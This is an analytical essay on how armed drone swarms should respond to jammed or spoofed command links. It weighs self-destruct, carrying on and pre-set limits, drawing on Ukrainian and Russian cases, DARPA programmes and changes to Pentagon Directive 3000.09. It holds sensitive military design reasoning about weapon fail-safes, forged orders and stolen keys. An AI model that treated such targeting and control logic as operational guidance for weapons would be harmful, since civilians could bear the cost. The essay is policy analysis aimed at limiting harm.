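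Test ranges manage the danger of destroying a drone in flight by keeping people away from the ground under the flight path, which an army cannot do in an enemy city. Planners can mark areas where destruction is acceptable, such as open water or empty fields, but a drone with a false position cannot tell whether it is over one. It can lock its weapon without knowing where it is, which seems a strong reason to make locking the normal response and destruction the exception.

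Self-destruct mechanisms also fail more often in war than in tests. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) found that about 10% of M85s, Israeli-designed bomblets with a self-destruct fuze, had failed to explode in southern Lebanon in 2006, against the 1% or so that supporters had advertised. If each of twelve armed drones had a 10% chance of keeping a live warhead, the chance of at least one on the ground would be 72%. At the mine protocol's limit of one in a thousand, it would be about 1%.

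A failed self-destruct device can also be worse for clearance teams than a plain dud, because the teams cannot know whether a timer is still running. But a drone without such a device may leave a live warhead every time it crashes after arming. The sensible response to duds is probably to add a second, passive mechanism, as in the mine protocol, so that a warhead that fails to explode still goes dead after a known time.

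Jamming usually reaches the whole swarm at once, so a rule that destroys each drone after sixty seconds of silence may destroy all of them in the same second. The silence might also be a false alarm, caused by a hill blocking the signal. At an assumed $50,000 a drone, losing twenty would cost $1 million and leave the troops waiting for them with no drones overhead.

The usual remedy is to take the most easily reversed steps first. The drone locks its weapon within seconds, then waits or flies home, and destroys itself only if it is about to come down where the enemy will capture it. A false alarm then takes the drone out of action for a few minutes.

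But if the operator can undo the lock by radio, so can an enemy who has the operator's keys. One solution is to require a separate key for unlocking, held by a different person at a different site. Another is to allow unlocking only by hand, on the ground, which is safer but means that every interruption ends the mission. The choice depends on how likely the enemy is to have stolen keys, which commanders usually don't find out in time.

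### Twenty drones with locked weapons

In the invented case, all twelve armed drones lock their weapons within seconds of the jamming. The six without approved targets lose nothing. When the order to change targets arrives thirty seconds later, it may alter the target lists, but it cannot unlock a weapon without the second key. The ambulance is therefore safe, and an enemy who sent the order cannot use it to cause a strike.

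Then any drone that can land flies home, as it would under the case for stopping. Munitions that cannot land come down in a disposal area on their own side, which the planner chose before launch.

A fuze timer protects the neutral state. The border is nine minutes away at 100 km/h, or seven and a half with a 20 km/h tailwind. If the drones flew straight out, they have been flying for 24 minutes, so a fuze set to expire 31 minutes after launch will do so before any of them can cross, wherever their navigation takes them. But the timer also rules out any target more than about 12 km further on, and a munition that reaches the disposal area after its fuze expires cannot blow itself up, so engineers have to clear it by hand.

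The two drones with mismatched positions should not destroy themselves, because they cannot determine what is below them. They should instead lock their weapons, let the fuze clocks run out, and erase their cryptographic keys as they come down. This leaves the enemy two airframes and perhaps some explosive. If an enemy has taken over their software, they may do none of this, and only a fuze clock that the software cannot control will still make the weapon harmless.

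None of the six approved targets is hit. If they were guns firing on the operator's own troops, the guns go on firing.

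## The case for carrying on with the mission

Troops under fire from those guns would want the drones to attack anyway. Ukrainian drone units, Western developers and some military planners argue more generally that where the enemy jams constantly, a drone that stops whenever its link fails will rarely reach a target. They also argue that the enemy gains little by attacking the link if the drone can work without it.

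### Why units under jamming want it

Jammers tend to protect the most valuable targets. The New York Times reported in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) that they became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions, and also appeared on tanks and rocket launchers. A drone that goes home when jammed would spare those targets. If jamming cuts off four in five drones before they arrive, a unit whose drones turn back when jammed has to launch five, on average, for each attack.

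The newspaper's reporter followed one such case. A Ukrainian pilot had twice sent ordinary quadcopters at warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts. Another crew then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator agreed on a building and handed control to the drone. It lost contact on its way down but still hit the wall. Nobody could say whether it had harmed any soldiers.

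A second reason is that crews are short of people. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Business Insider, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics said autonomous functions let one operator control more drones, which matters to the smaller army.

Drones that need a command link are still useful. Piloted drones outnumbered partly autonomous ones at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds. Russian and Ukrainian forces also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that they turned to cable in 2024 and early 2025 because automatic guidance was not working well enough. But a cable limits a drone's range, and drones flying close together could tangle their cables.

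Autonomy also does not protect a drone from physical attack. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ukrainian crews brought down an AI-equipped Russian Molniya drone over Zaporizhzhia by hitting it with interceptor drones.

### Three meanings of carrying on

People who say that a drone should carry on can mean quite different things, depending on how much a person decided before the link failed:

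- Flying the planned route: the drone keeps to the path and timetable that planners loaded before launch, and may come home at the end without attacking anything.
- Finishing an attack: the operator has already chosen a particular target, and the drone completes the strike alone.
- Choosing new targets: the software finds something to attack that no person picked out.

Evidence that drones can do one of these says little about the others, and public accounts often run them together.

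### Flying the planned route

The best-known case is Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, the SBU said that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI, and that their warheads went off automatically when the drones touched a specific target. It claimed that the drones hit 41 aircraft and damaged most of them beyond repair.

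Outside analysts could check the damage, and they found less than Ukraine had estimated. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported a US estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and about ten destroyed. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) used satellite images and video to count twelve destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Janes also reported that an attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

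The claim about lost signals is harder to check, since a picture of a burnt bomber doesn't show who was steering the drone that hit it. In *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, TWZ, an American defence news site, said it could not confirm the claim. Janes saw evidence of pre-programmed flight in the released control footage, but judged that operators probably took manual control near the targets. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, found no public confirmation that the drones had used AI to strike autonomously, although it thought AI had probably helped with aiming.

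Continuing along a route takes little AI. The drones ran ArduPilot, which users can set to ignore a lost link. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits that software with keeping drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal. The SBU's statement about warheads could also describe a simple fuze that fires on impact. So there is good evidence that Ukraine planned for drones to keep flying without a signal, but the SBU's claim is the only evidence that any of them finished an attack that way.

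Ukraine now uses a similar division of labour in its group-control system, which one battalion has been using to deliver supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes. The ministry said the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month.

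The ministry credits "secure communications" with keeping the drones on course, so this is useful evidence about navigation under jamming but not about a lost link. If the link failed just before the final minutes, a cargo drone could drop its load in the wrong place or bring it home. An armed drone in the same position would still need a person to make a decision.

### Finishing an attack

The evidence is much stronger for AI guidance in the last stage of flight. In July 2026 Trench Art, a publication that covers the war in Ukraine, said this guidance had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian units. It said large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on longer-range winged drones. According to The New York Times, one Ukrainian company had supplied more than 50,000 such guidance modules by the end of 2025.

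Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former operator, explained in the 24 Канал report that the operator finds and marks a target, and the drone then follows it and corrects its own course until impact. He said the Hornet, a winged attack drone, already does this. Its satellite link can drop out in a steep dive even without enemy interference, so a Hornet that aborted whenever it lost contact would sometimes abort because of its own manoeuvre.

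Zhluktenko insisted that a person makes the final choice of target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that the Ukrainian government also holds that a human must decide on any strike. Outsiders cannot always verify this. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reported that it was very difficult to tell what part AI plays in the Hornet's decision to strike, and the manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system.

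A weapon that has locked onto a target can still hit the wrong thing. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". It has improved quickly since, but soldiers who work with these weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones under skilled human control.

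The time a drone flies without an operator also matters. The Ukrainian company's first modules could take over 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 the distance had reached 2,000 metres. At 100 km/h, that increases the time from about 14 seconds to 72. In a demonstration with an unarmed drone, the test pilot twice took back control just before it reached a moving car, which would have been impossible with the link down.

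### Choosing new targets

A Swedish trial has become the usual example of a drone that picks its own target. In January 2026, a small drone running software from Scaleout Systems flew over a test range in Karlskoga, spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Amir's, reports that people defined and launched the mission, and that a pilot stood by but did not have to step in.

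The trial showed that a small drone can use its own computer to find, rank and hit a target within limits that people set. Because the link stayed up throughout, the trial did not show how the drone would behave if the link failed. It also did not show how the drone would behave if people who should be spared were standing near the vehicle.

The closest thing to a combat test is disputed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had cut their own links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then searched for and attacked targets without any human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and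 we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found what the operators took to be a couple of soldiers and a truck. This approach is tolerable only if everyone in the area is a lawful target, and the people launching the drones have to be sure of that before launch.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia struck a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe planners sent the drone to an approximate location, where AI chose the final target by recognising objects such as propane tanks. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found the recognition software, unencrypted,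 in the wreckage. Because the drone hit a wall, the choice of target may not have caused the deaths, but sending an armed drone to look for targets in a city was dangerous whichever object the software selected.

Defenders of this kind of autonomy argue that an army will lose if it waits for permission that jamming has blocked. Small Wars Journal objects that distinguishing soldiers from civilians and weighing civilian harm against military gain take human judgement, and that it becomes unclear who answers for a mistake. A drone with no link may also leave no video or operator's log, so investigators have little evidence. A flat rule against choosing new targets while the link is down is central to the case for acting only within limits set beforehand.

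### What the American programmes built

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on the problem for more than a decade. Its programme CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) held its final demonstration in the Arizona desert in February 2019. In four runs, six real drones flew alongside as many as 14 simulated ones, against simulated targets and threats (DARPA, 2019). The aircraft completed their objectives even with communications down and GPS unavailable.

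Before DARPA's CODE software, a drone that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the drones could share information and respond together to targets and threats that appeared during the flight. This was a step from flying a planned route towards choosing new targets, but DARPA did not say who would approve an attack on a target that appeared while the drones were out of contact. It also did not publish how many targets the drones missed or misidentified. The drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft on which the Navy planned to use the software after taking it over.

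A later programme, Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy (REMA), had a narrower aim. DARPA (2023) observed that jamming forces small drones to abort, return to their starting point or crash, and asked companies for an add-on that would let commercial drones continue a predefined mission without their operator. It planned to issue new software every three months at first, then every month. DARPA (2024) announced the contracts in February 2024, 70 business days after conceiving the programme.

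Salerno-Garthwaite, in *DARPA delivers on drone autonomy*, interviewed the programme's manager after the first three-month round and reported that the agency had delivered the plug-in autonomy it promised. DARPA has since marked the programme complete, but its *Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy* page lists no results. The public therefore cannot tell how often a drone with the add-on completed its mission under jamming or carried out the wrong one.

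Newer American efforts focus on controlling many drones at once. Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. In 2024 the Pentagon hired companies to write software for it, some to keep drones connected despite interference and others to coordinate large groups. In the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, uncrewed jets will fly alongside crewed fighters, and according to Small Wars Journal, the intention is that people will still decide when to use force. The Pentagon has published little about what any of these aircraft will do if the network still fails.

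### A cancelled mission and a false position

The most serious objection to carrying on is that a drone following its last orders will attack even if somebody called off the mission while the drone was out of contact. A ceasefire may have begun, the operator's own infantry may have taken the position, or a family may have moved into the building.

Advocates reply that armies have always used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and that the first generations of cruise missiles flew for an hour or more with no way to change their instructions. This seems a fair reply for a drone that is 72 seconds from a target its operator has just looked at. It is also fair for Spiderweb, where the targets were bombers parked on military airfields and were unlikely to become civilian objects during the flight. It is much weaker for a vehicle on a village street twenty minutes away. The strength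 of the reply depends on how long the drone flies alone and how fast the scene around the target can change, so a planner could let a drone fly longer without contact toward a fixed military site than toward anything that moves.

A second reply is that a drone can keep listening for orders while it continues its mission and, like a drone that stops, obey a recall but refuse any new order to strike. This is probably the best arrangement, although a recall can't get through if the jamming never lifts.

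False navigation data creates a different problem, because a drone can follow its instructions perfectly and still be in the wrong place. Some have strayed into the Baltic states, far from the battlefield. Advocates of carrying on answer that the newest drones can navigate without satellites. According to the 24 Канал report, some Ukrainian drones compare what their cameras see with stored satellite images of the ground, so a false satellite signal can't mislead them. Cloud, darkness or fresh snow can still prevent a match, and the drone then doesn't know where it is.

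A drone that attacks only what its operator marked also does less harm when it is lost than one that dives on a set of coordinates. It will usually find nothing to attack, though the Lancet that hit the debris was an exception.

Onboard software can replace a swarm's link to its operator, but drones that plan together also need links to each other. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that jamming or spoofing these links is an even more serious concern for a largely autonomous swarm than jamming is for a human-controlled mission. The simplest answer is to give each drone its own target before launch, so that it can finish without hearing from the others. But the group then loses the ability to adapt that CODE was built to provide, so if one drone is shot down, no other takes over its target.

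### What the twenty drones would do

In the invented case, the choice for the eight unarmed drones is easy. They fly their planned routes, record what they see and come home. The operator loses nothing if the jamming was a false alarm, and still gets pictures of the area if it was real.

The six armed drones with approved targets fly on to attack them. Suppose the targets were 5 km, or three minutes' flight, away when the jamming began. The order to change targets arrives thirty seconds later, with two and a half minutes left. Obeying it could let an enemy choose the targets, but ignoring it could mean a strike beside the ambulance.

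Neither result is acceptable, but the planner can avoid both by having the drones treat any authenticated change of target only as a cancellation of the old target. If the order is genuine, the drones spare the ambulance but do not attack the new target. If it comes from an enemy with a stolen key, the enemy saves its guns but cannot direct the strike at anyone else. The drones ignore a forged order that fails authentication and attack the original target.

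This would change if the drones were only 1 km away when the jamming began. They would reach their targets in 36 seconds, and the order would arrive six seconds before impact. Some drones could not turn away in that time, so operators should approve a target only if they would accept a strike on it without reviewing it again.

For the six armed drones without targets, carrying on could mean three things. If it means flying the planned route, they complete it and return with their weapons locked, or come down in the disposal area if they cannot land. If it means finishing an attack, they have none to finish. If it means letting their software choose new targets, they start searching 15 km from a neutral state, with an ambulance somewhere below them and nobody able to stop them. That risk hardly seems worth the chance of a few more hits.

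The two drones with mismatched positions should carry on only if their cameras can confirm where they are. Otherwise they may stray into the neutral state, so they should return using their compasses and motion sensors, even if they had approved targets.

If no change of target had arrived, and the approved targets were the guns firing on the operator's troops, the drones would have hit at least some of those guns.

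## The case for acting only within limits set beforehand

A commander can order an attack on those guns without letting any drone look for targets by itself. Before launch, the commander decides what the swarm may do at each stage of the mission if its link fails or is suspect. After that, the software can only take permissions away. No message over a doubtful link can add a target, enlarge the area or allow more time. The drones regain full authority only when a person re-establishes control, through a second channel with its own key or by hand on the ground.

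Let A₀ be the set of actions the drones are allowed at the last trusted contact, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the sets allowed at each later step without trusted contact. The rule is that each set must be contained in the one before it (A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …). The drones then never act outside A₀, which the commander has already accepted, whatever an enemy transmits, even with stolen keys. This holds only while the drones' own software and sensors are sound. An enemy can still shrink the set until no actions are left, and the mission then fails.

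### How a contingency plan sets the limits

Crews of large drones such as the Reaper already load a route for the drone to fly if it loses its command link, and they revise it during the flight. A contingency plan for an armed swarm has to cover more than the route, and it needs four kinds of limit.

The area limit marks on a map where the drones may fly, and a smaller area inside that where they may use weapons. A drone can stay within these boundaries only if it knows its position. The time limit is harder for an enemy to tamper with, because a clock on the aircraft needs no outside signal. The clock must not correct itself from navigation satellites during the flight, because an enemy who forges their signals can also forge the time. The target list names particular objects and describes each one so that the drone can check it against its camera images. The plan permits each action separately,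 so a drone that loses permission to strike can keep filming.

| Stage | Trusted link | Lost or doubtful link |
|---|---|---|
| Over the swarm's own side | Fly the route with weapons locked | Hold for a minute, then return |
| Past the front, no approved target | Film, and offer targets to the operator | Lock weapons; finish the route or return |
| Approved target, recent approval | Attack, or accept a new target | Attack that target only; accept a cancellation |
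| Approved target, expired approval | Ask the operator again | Lock weapons and return |
| Flying home | Accept a new task | Return or use the disposal area; accept no order to strike |

Most of the right-hand column comes from the cases for stopping and for making the weapon harmless. Only one row allows an attack.

### Why worst cases matter more without a link

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gave the best-known argument for such limits in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Scharre argues that a person who chooses each target can notice the first wrong strike and stop, but an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake may keep attacking the wrong things until it runs out of ammunition or somebody regains control. He calls the harm it could do in that time its damage potential. Copies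 of a weapon also share their software, so an enemy who finds a flaw in one may be able to turn a whole fleet against its own side.

A lost link makes a mistake worse, because nobody can regain control and the mistake can continue until the battery runs out. Twelve armed drones allowed to attack anything that looks like a gun in a given area could make twelve wrong strikes. If only six have approved targets, and each approval lasts five minutes, the worst case is six wrong strikes within five minutes, near places an operator has looked at.

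Supporters of wider autonomy can answer that the worst case is rare, while enemy guns kill people every day. That is a good reason not to set the limits at zero. But a planner can calculate the worst case before launch, while any estimate of how likely a mistake is under a new kind of jamming is mostly guesswork.

The Red Cross proposed similar limits out of concern for civilians. In its 2021 position, it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. A planner can set all of these limits before launch. The Red Cross also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, which requires a working link. A jammed swarm could come close to meeting that requirement only if it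 spent very little time without contact.

### The sentence that the Pentagon dropped

The United States has published the most detailed national policy, Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), dealt directly with lost links in one sentence. Under "degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A 2017 amendment kept the sentence.

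The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. Some other wording changed too.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No engagement of targets the operator had not selected (semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms) | No separate rule |
| A weapon that cannot keep to its limits | Must end the engagement or "seek" operator input; names only a time limit | Must end the engagement or "obtain" operator input; adds area and other constraints |
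| Outside interference | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon's operation |
| Minimising failure | No definition | Reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives |

Both versions list jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, and both give the choice of ending the engagement or asking the operator, so neither provision was new in 2023.

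The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a drone under jamming. Such a drone can transmit a request for input that nobody hears, and a lenient reader of the 2012 text might have thought that enough. Under the 2023 wording, a drone that can no longer keep to its limits and has no link must end the engagement, because it cannot obtain input. A drone that loses its link while still inside its limits may carry on.

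The directive's 2023 definition of failure adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The Pentagon clearly did not want to require every jammed weapon to return to base.

The 2012 sentence required an "authorized" operator. The 2023 text also drops that word and defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Read literally, that includes a hijacker with stolen keys. Pentagon officials are unlikely to read it that way, and the directive separately requires safeguards against interference, but the 2012 wording was clearer.

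### Does the 2023 definition keep the old rule?

The US Department of Defense defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval only if they have no such mode, so this drone would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

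The 2012 sentence was not an absolute ban either, since senior officials could approve a weapon that did not meet it. Much the same people therefore decide under both versions. Kahn, writing for Lawfare, judged the update not that different in substance from the original. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the Pentagon's Michael Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

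Still, removing the old sentence removed a design requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. The current definition depends on what people intend the weapon to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can run fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Once the link fails, the crew can no longer apply that doctrine, and the drone's software determines what it attacks. Restoring the sentence would add little burden, since the exemption already assumes that the weapon behaves as the sentence required.

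The definition also determines what may go on a target list. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who lists six guns that an operator has seen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, but one who lists "any gun in this valley" is using an autonomous weapon, even if the valley is small.

A semi-autonomous drone may still track, identify and prioritise targets on the operator's list and time its attack. If one drone is shot down, another could therefore take over its target without attacking anything the operator had not selected.

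### What binds fully autonomous weapons

Neither version forbids a fully autonomous weapon from choosing targets without a command link. Under the 2023 text, the senior officials must check that the weapon stays within limits of time and area or stops, that its design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that testing plans cover enemy action. The weapon may need a new review if the enemy countermeasures its maker expects change substantially, so a new kind of jamming could in principle trigger one.

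The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review. The 2023 clause lacks that exception, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews.

The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review. The 2023 version added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, not people. Escort drones that shoot down interceptors attacking a swarm seem to qualify. But the exemption depends on a design that lets operators stop an engagement, which they cannot do through jamming, and it is unclear from the text what happens then. A contingency plan could cover this case by letting the escorts fire only at uncrewed interceptors approaching the swarm, and only for a few minutes.

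Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined. Outsiders also have few examples to go by because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about specific weapons in the review process.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

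On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The memorandum doesn't address lost links, but it requires military AI to be both robust and controllable, and those requirements can conflict when a swarm is jammed. Robustness means performing even outside the intended conditions, which favours carrying on, but controllability means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, which they cannot do without a link.

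The deadline fell on 3 September. No new text appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still used the 2023 review as its working example and treated revising it as one of several proposed remedies for slow procurement. A memo of 30 November set dates for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. The milestones listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) include guidance to the forces but no revised directive. So the published American rule on lost communications is still the 2023 one, without the old sentence.

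A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the defence secretary six questions. He asked how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether it had assessed the risk that adversaries would provoke such incidents to get allies to close their bases and airspace to American forces. Both questions matter for a swarm near a neutral border, where an enemy may gain more by causing one strike in the wrong country than by shooting down all twenty drones.

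The Senate Armed Services Committee took a firmer line in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. If Congress passes it, the draft would write the 2023 review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in authority over lethal force.

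If investigators recover the drone, the records would help them work out what it did while nobody could see it. Manual control is less useful here, because an operator whose link is jammed has already lost it. A clause on what the weapon may do without manual control would be more useful.

### British, NATO and Chinese positions

Britain comes closest to endorsing limits set beforehand. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required human involvement suited to the context, and accepted that this could mean supervising in real time or setting the system's operating parameters. It did not specify the parameters, or what should happen when a link fails.

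NATO's airworthiness standard for larger drones, STANAG 4671, requires the manufacturer to establish a strategy for handling loss of the command link and include it in the flight manual. This requirement concerns flight safety, not targeting. The alliance's 2021 principles for military AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that an acceptable autonomous weapon is one that people can suspend at any time. Applied strictly, that would rule out any drone that continues to its strike while jammed, including Chinese ones. But this is a diplomatic position, and China has published no rule showing that its own forces follow it. None of the three seems to have published anything as specific as the sentence the Pentagon dropped.

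### Whose orders count

Authentication cannot show that a key's holder was entitled to give a particular order, so the plan has to list who may give which orders. A sensible arrangement lets many people restrict what the swarm may do and very few expand it. Any headquarters in the chain of command, or an infantry unit about to enter the target area, could cancel a strike, but only the operator's own station could approve one, and only over a trusted link.

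The manufacturer may have access too. Many drones take software updates from their makers, and whoever can change the software can change the limits. The White House memorandum bars both companies and adversaries from having the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This concern was central to a 2026 court case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation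 Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Drone buyers face the same problem, though the ruling was not about drones. They need a way to change the software quickly, which the 2023 directive requires so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. But if updates can be sent in flight, an enemy could take over the update channel and use it as a second command link. It is safest to install updates only on the ground.

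Wood and Hamilton observe that even small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour, and that testing a new version can take longer than building it. The limits should therefore sit in separate, simple code that retraining does not change. Then, if an update makes the recognition model worse, the swarm may misidentify a gun, but it cannot attack outside the set area or after the set time has run out.

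### Stale plans and orders inside the limits

Because a plan can go stale, each approval needs an expiry time. How late that can be depends on how quickly somebody who should be spared can reach the target. If the operator has checked that the ground is clear out to a distance R, the warhead is dangerous out to r, and the fastest likely newcomer moves at speed v, the approval is good for about

T = (R − r) / v

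If the ground is clear for 500 metres around a target and the warhead is dangerous to 50 metres, someone on foot at 5 km/h needs more than five minutes to come into danger, while a car at 50 km/h needs 32 seconds. For a three-minute flight to a target beside a road, the operator would have to check about 2.5 km of road in each direction. This calculation leaves out people already hidden in a building, so it gives the longest defensible time, and a strike within that time may still be unsafe.

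The expiry of approvals also works when false orders make the link look healthy, provided no radio message can renew an approval unless the operator has looked at the target again. An enemy who controls the operator's station can fake that check too, which leaves a hard limit on total flight time as the last barrier. That time limit also restricts how far a drone with a false position reading can carry an unlocked weapon.

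A forged order can also cause harm while staying within the limits. If the drones may hold for ten minutes and then attack any of six targets, an enemy with a stolen key can make them wait until a bus stops beside a target and then strike. Commanders tend to check the sequence they expect, but here they have to check that they would accept any combination of actions the plan allows. The simplest protection is to allow fewer combinations, for instance by requiring a drone that has held to check its target again before striking.

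Perhaps the most likely failure is that commanders under pressure will widen the limits. A commander short of drones can set a 20 km square, a two-hour window and a long target list, and still claim to be acting within limits set beforehand. The Russian drone that planners reportedly sent to an approximate location in Zaporizhzhia had limits only in a loose sense. Calculating the worst case for each plan, as Scharre's argument suggests, would at least show the commander how much harm the wider limits could allow.

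The limits can also keep the swarm from defending friendly infantry. If the infantry comes under attack from a new position while the link is doubtful, the operator cannot redirect the drones overhead, and the infantry has to wait for artillery or for another swarm launched with new orders.

### What the twenty drones would do

Suppose the six approved targets are all guns, five in open fields and one beside a road. The operator looked at all six just as the jamming began, and the drones are three minutes away. By the formula, the plan gives the field guns five minutes and the roadside gun 32 seconds.

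The order to change targets arrives after thirty seconds. As in the case for carrying on, it can only cancel attacks. Removing the roadside gun from the target list leaves the other five attacks in place, while replacing the whole list cancels all six.

The approval for the roadside gun expires two seconds later, whether or not an order has come through, and the drone assigned to it locks its weapon and turns back. If the ambulance is there, the drones spare it even when the operator's message never reaches them.

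The drones attacking the field guns arrive after three minutes, with two of their five left. If their position readings are false and they miss the guns, they may search only for those two minutes. Even with a 20 km/h tailwind they could cover at most 10 km by then, so none of them could attack across the neutral border 15 km away. A drone could still stray over the border afterwards, but its weapon would be locked.

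The six armed drones without targets lock their weapons and go home, or to the disposal area if they cannot land. The two with mismatched positions do the same if they are armed, because they cannot check whether they are inside the area limit. The eight unarmed drones, which the American directive does not cover, keep filming until their own time limit and then return.

Under the 2023 definition, this whole mission counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because an operator selected each gun. If the commander had told the other six armed drones to attack any gun they found, three senior officials would have had to approve the mission months or years earlier.

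## Can a drone tell a hostile signal from a broken one?

A contingency plan for a link that may be compromised is useful only if the drone can detect the problem. A drone that always turns back when messages stop, or always flies on, responds the same way whatever the cause. Every other default depends on the software detecting that an enemy may be tampering with the drone's signals.

A timer can detect silence, but no single check reliably detects deception, so engineers combine several, and each has gaps.

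### Who sent the order

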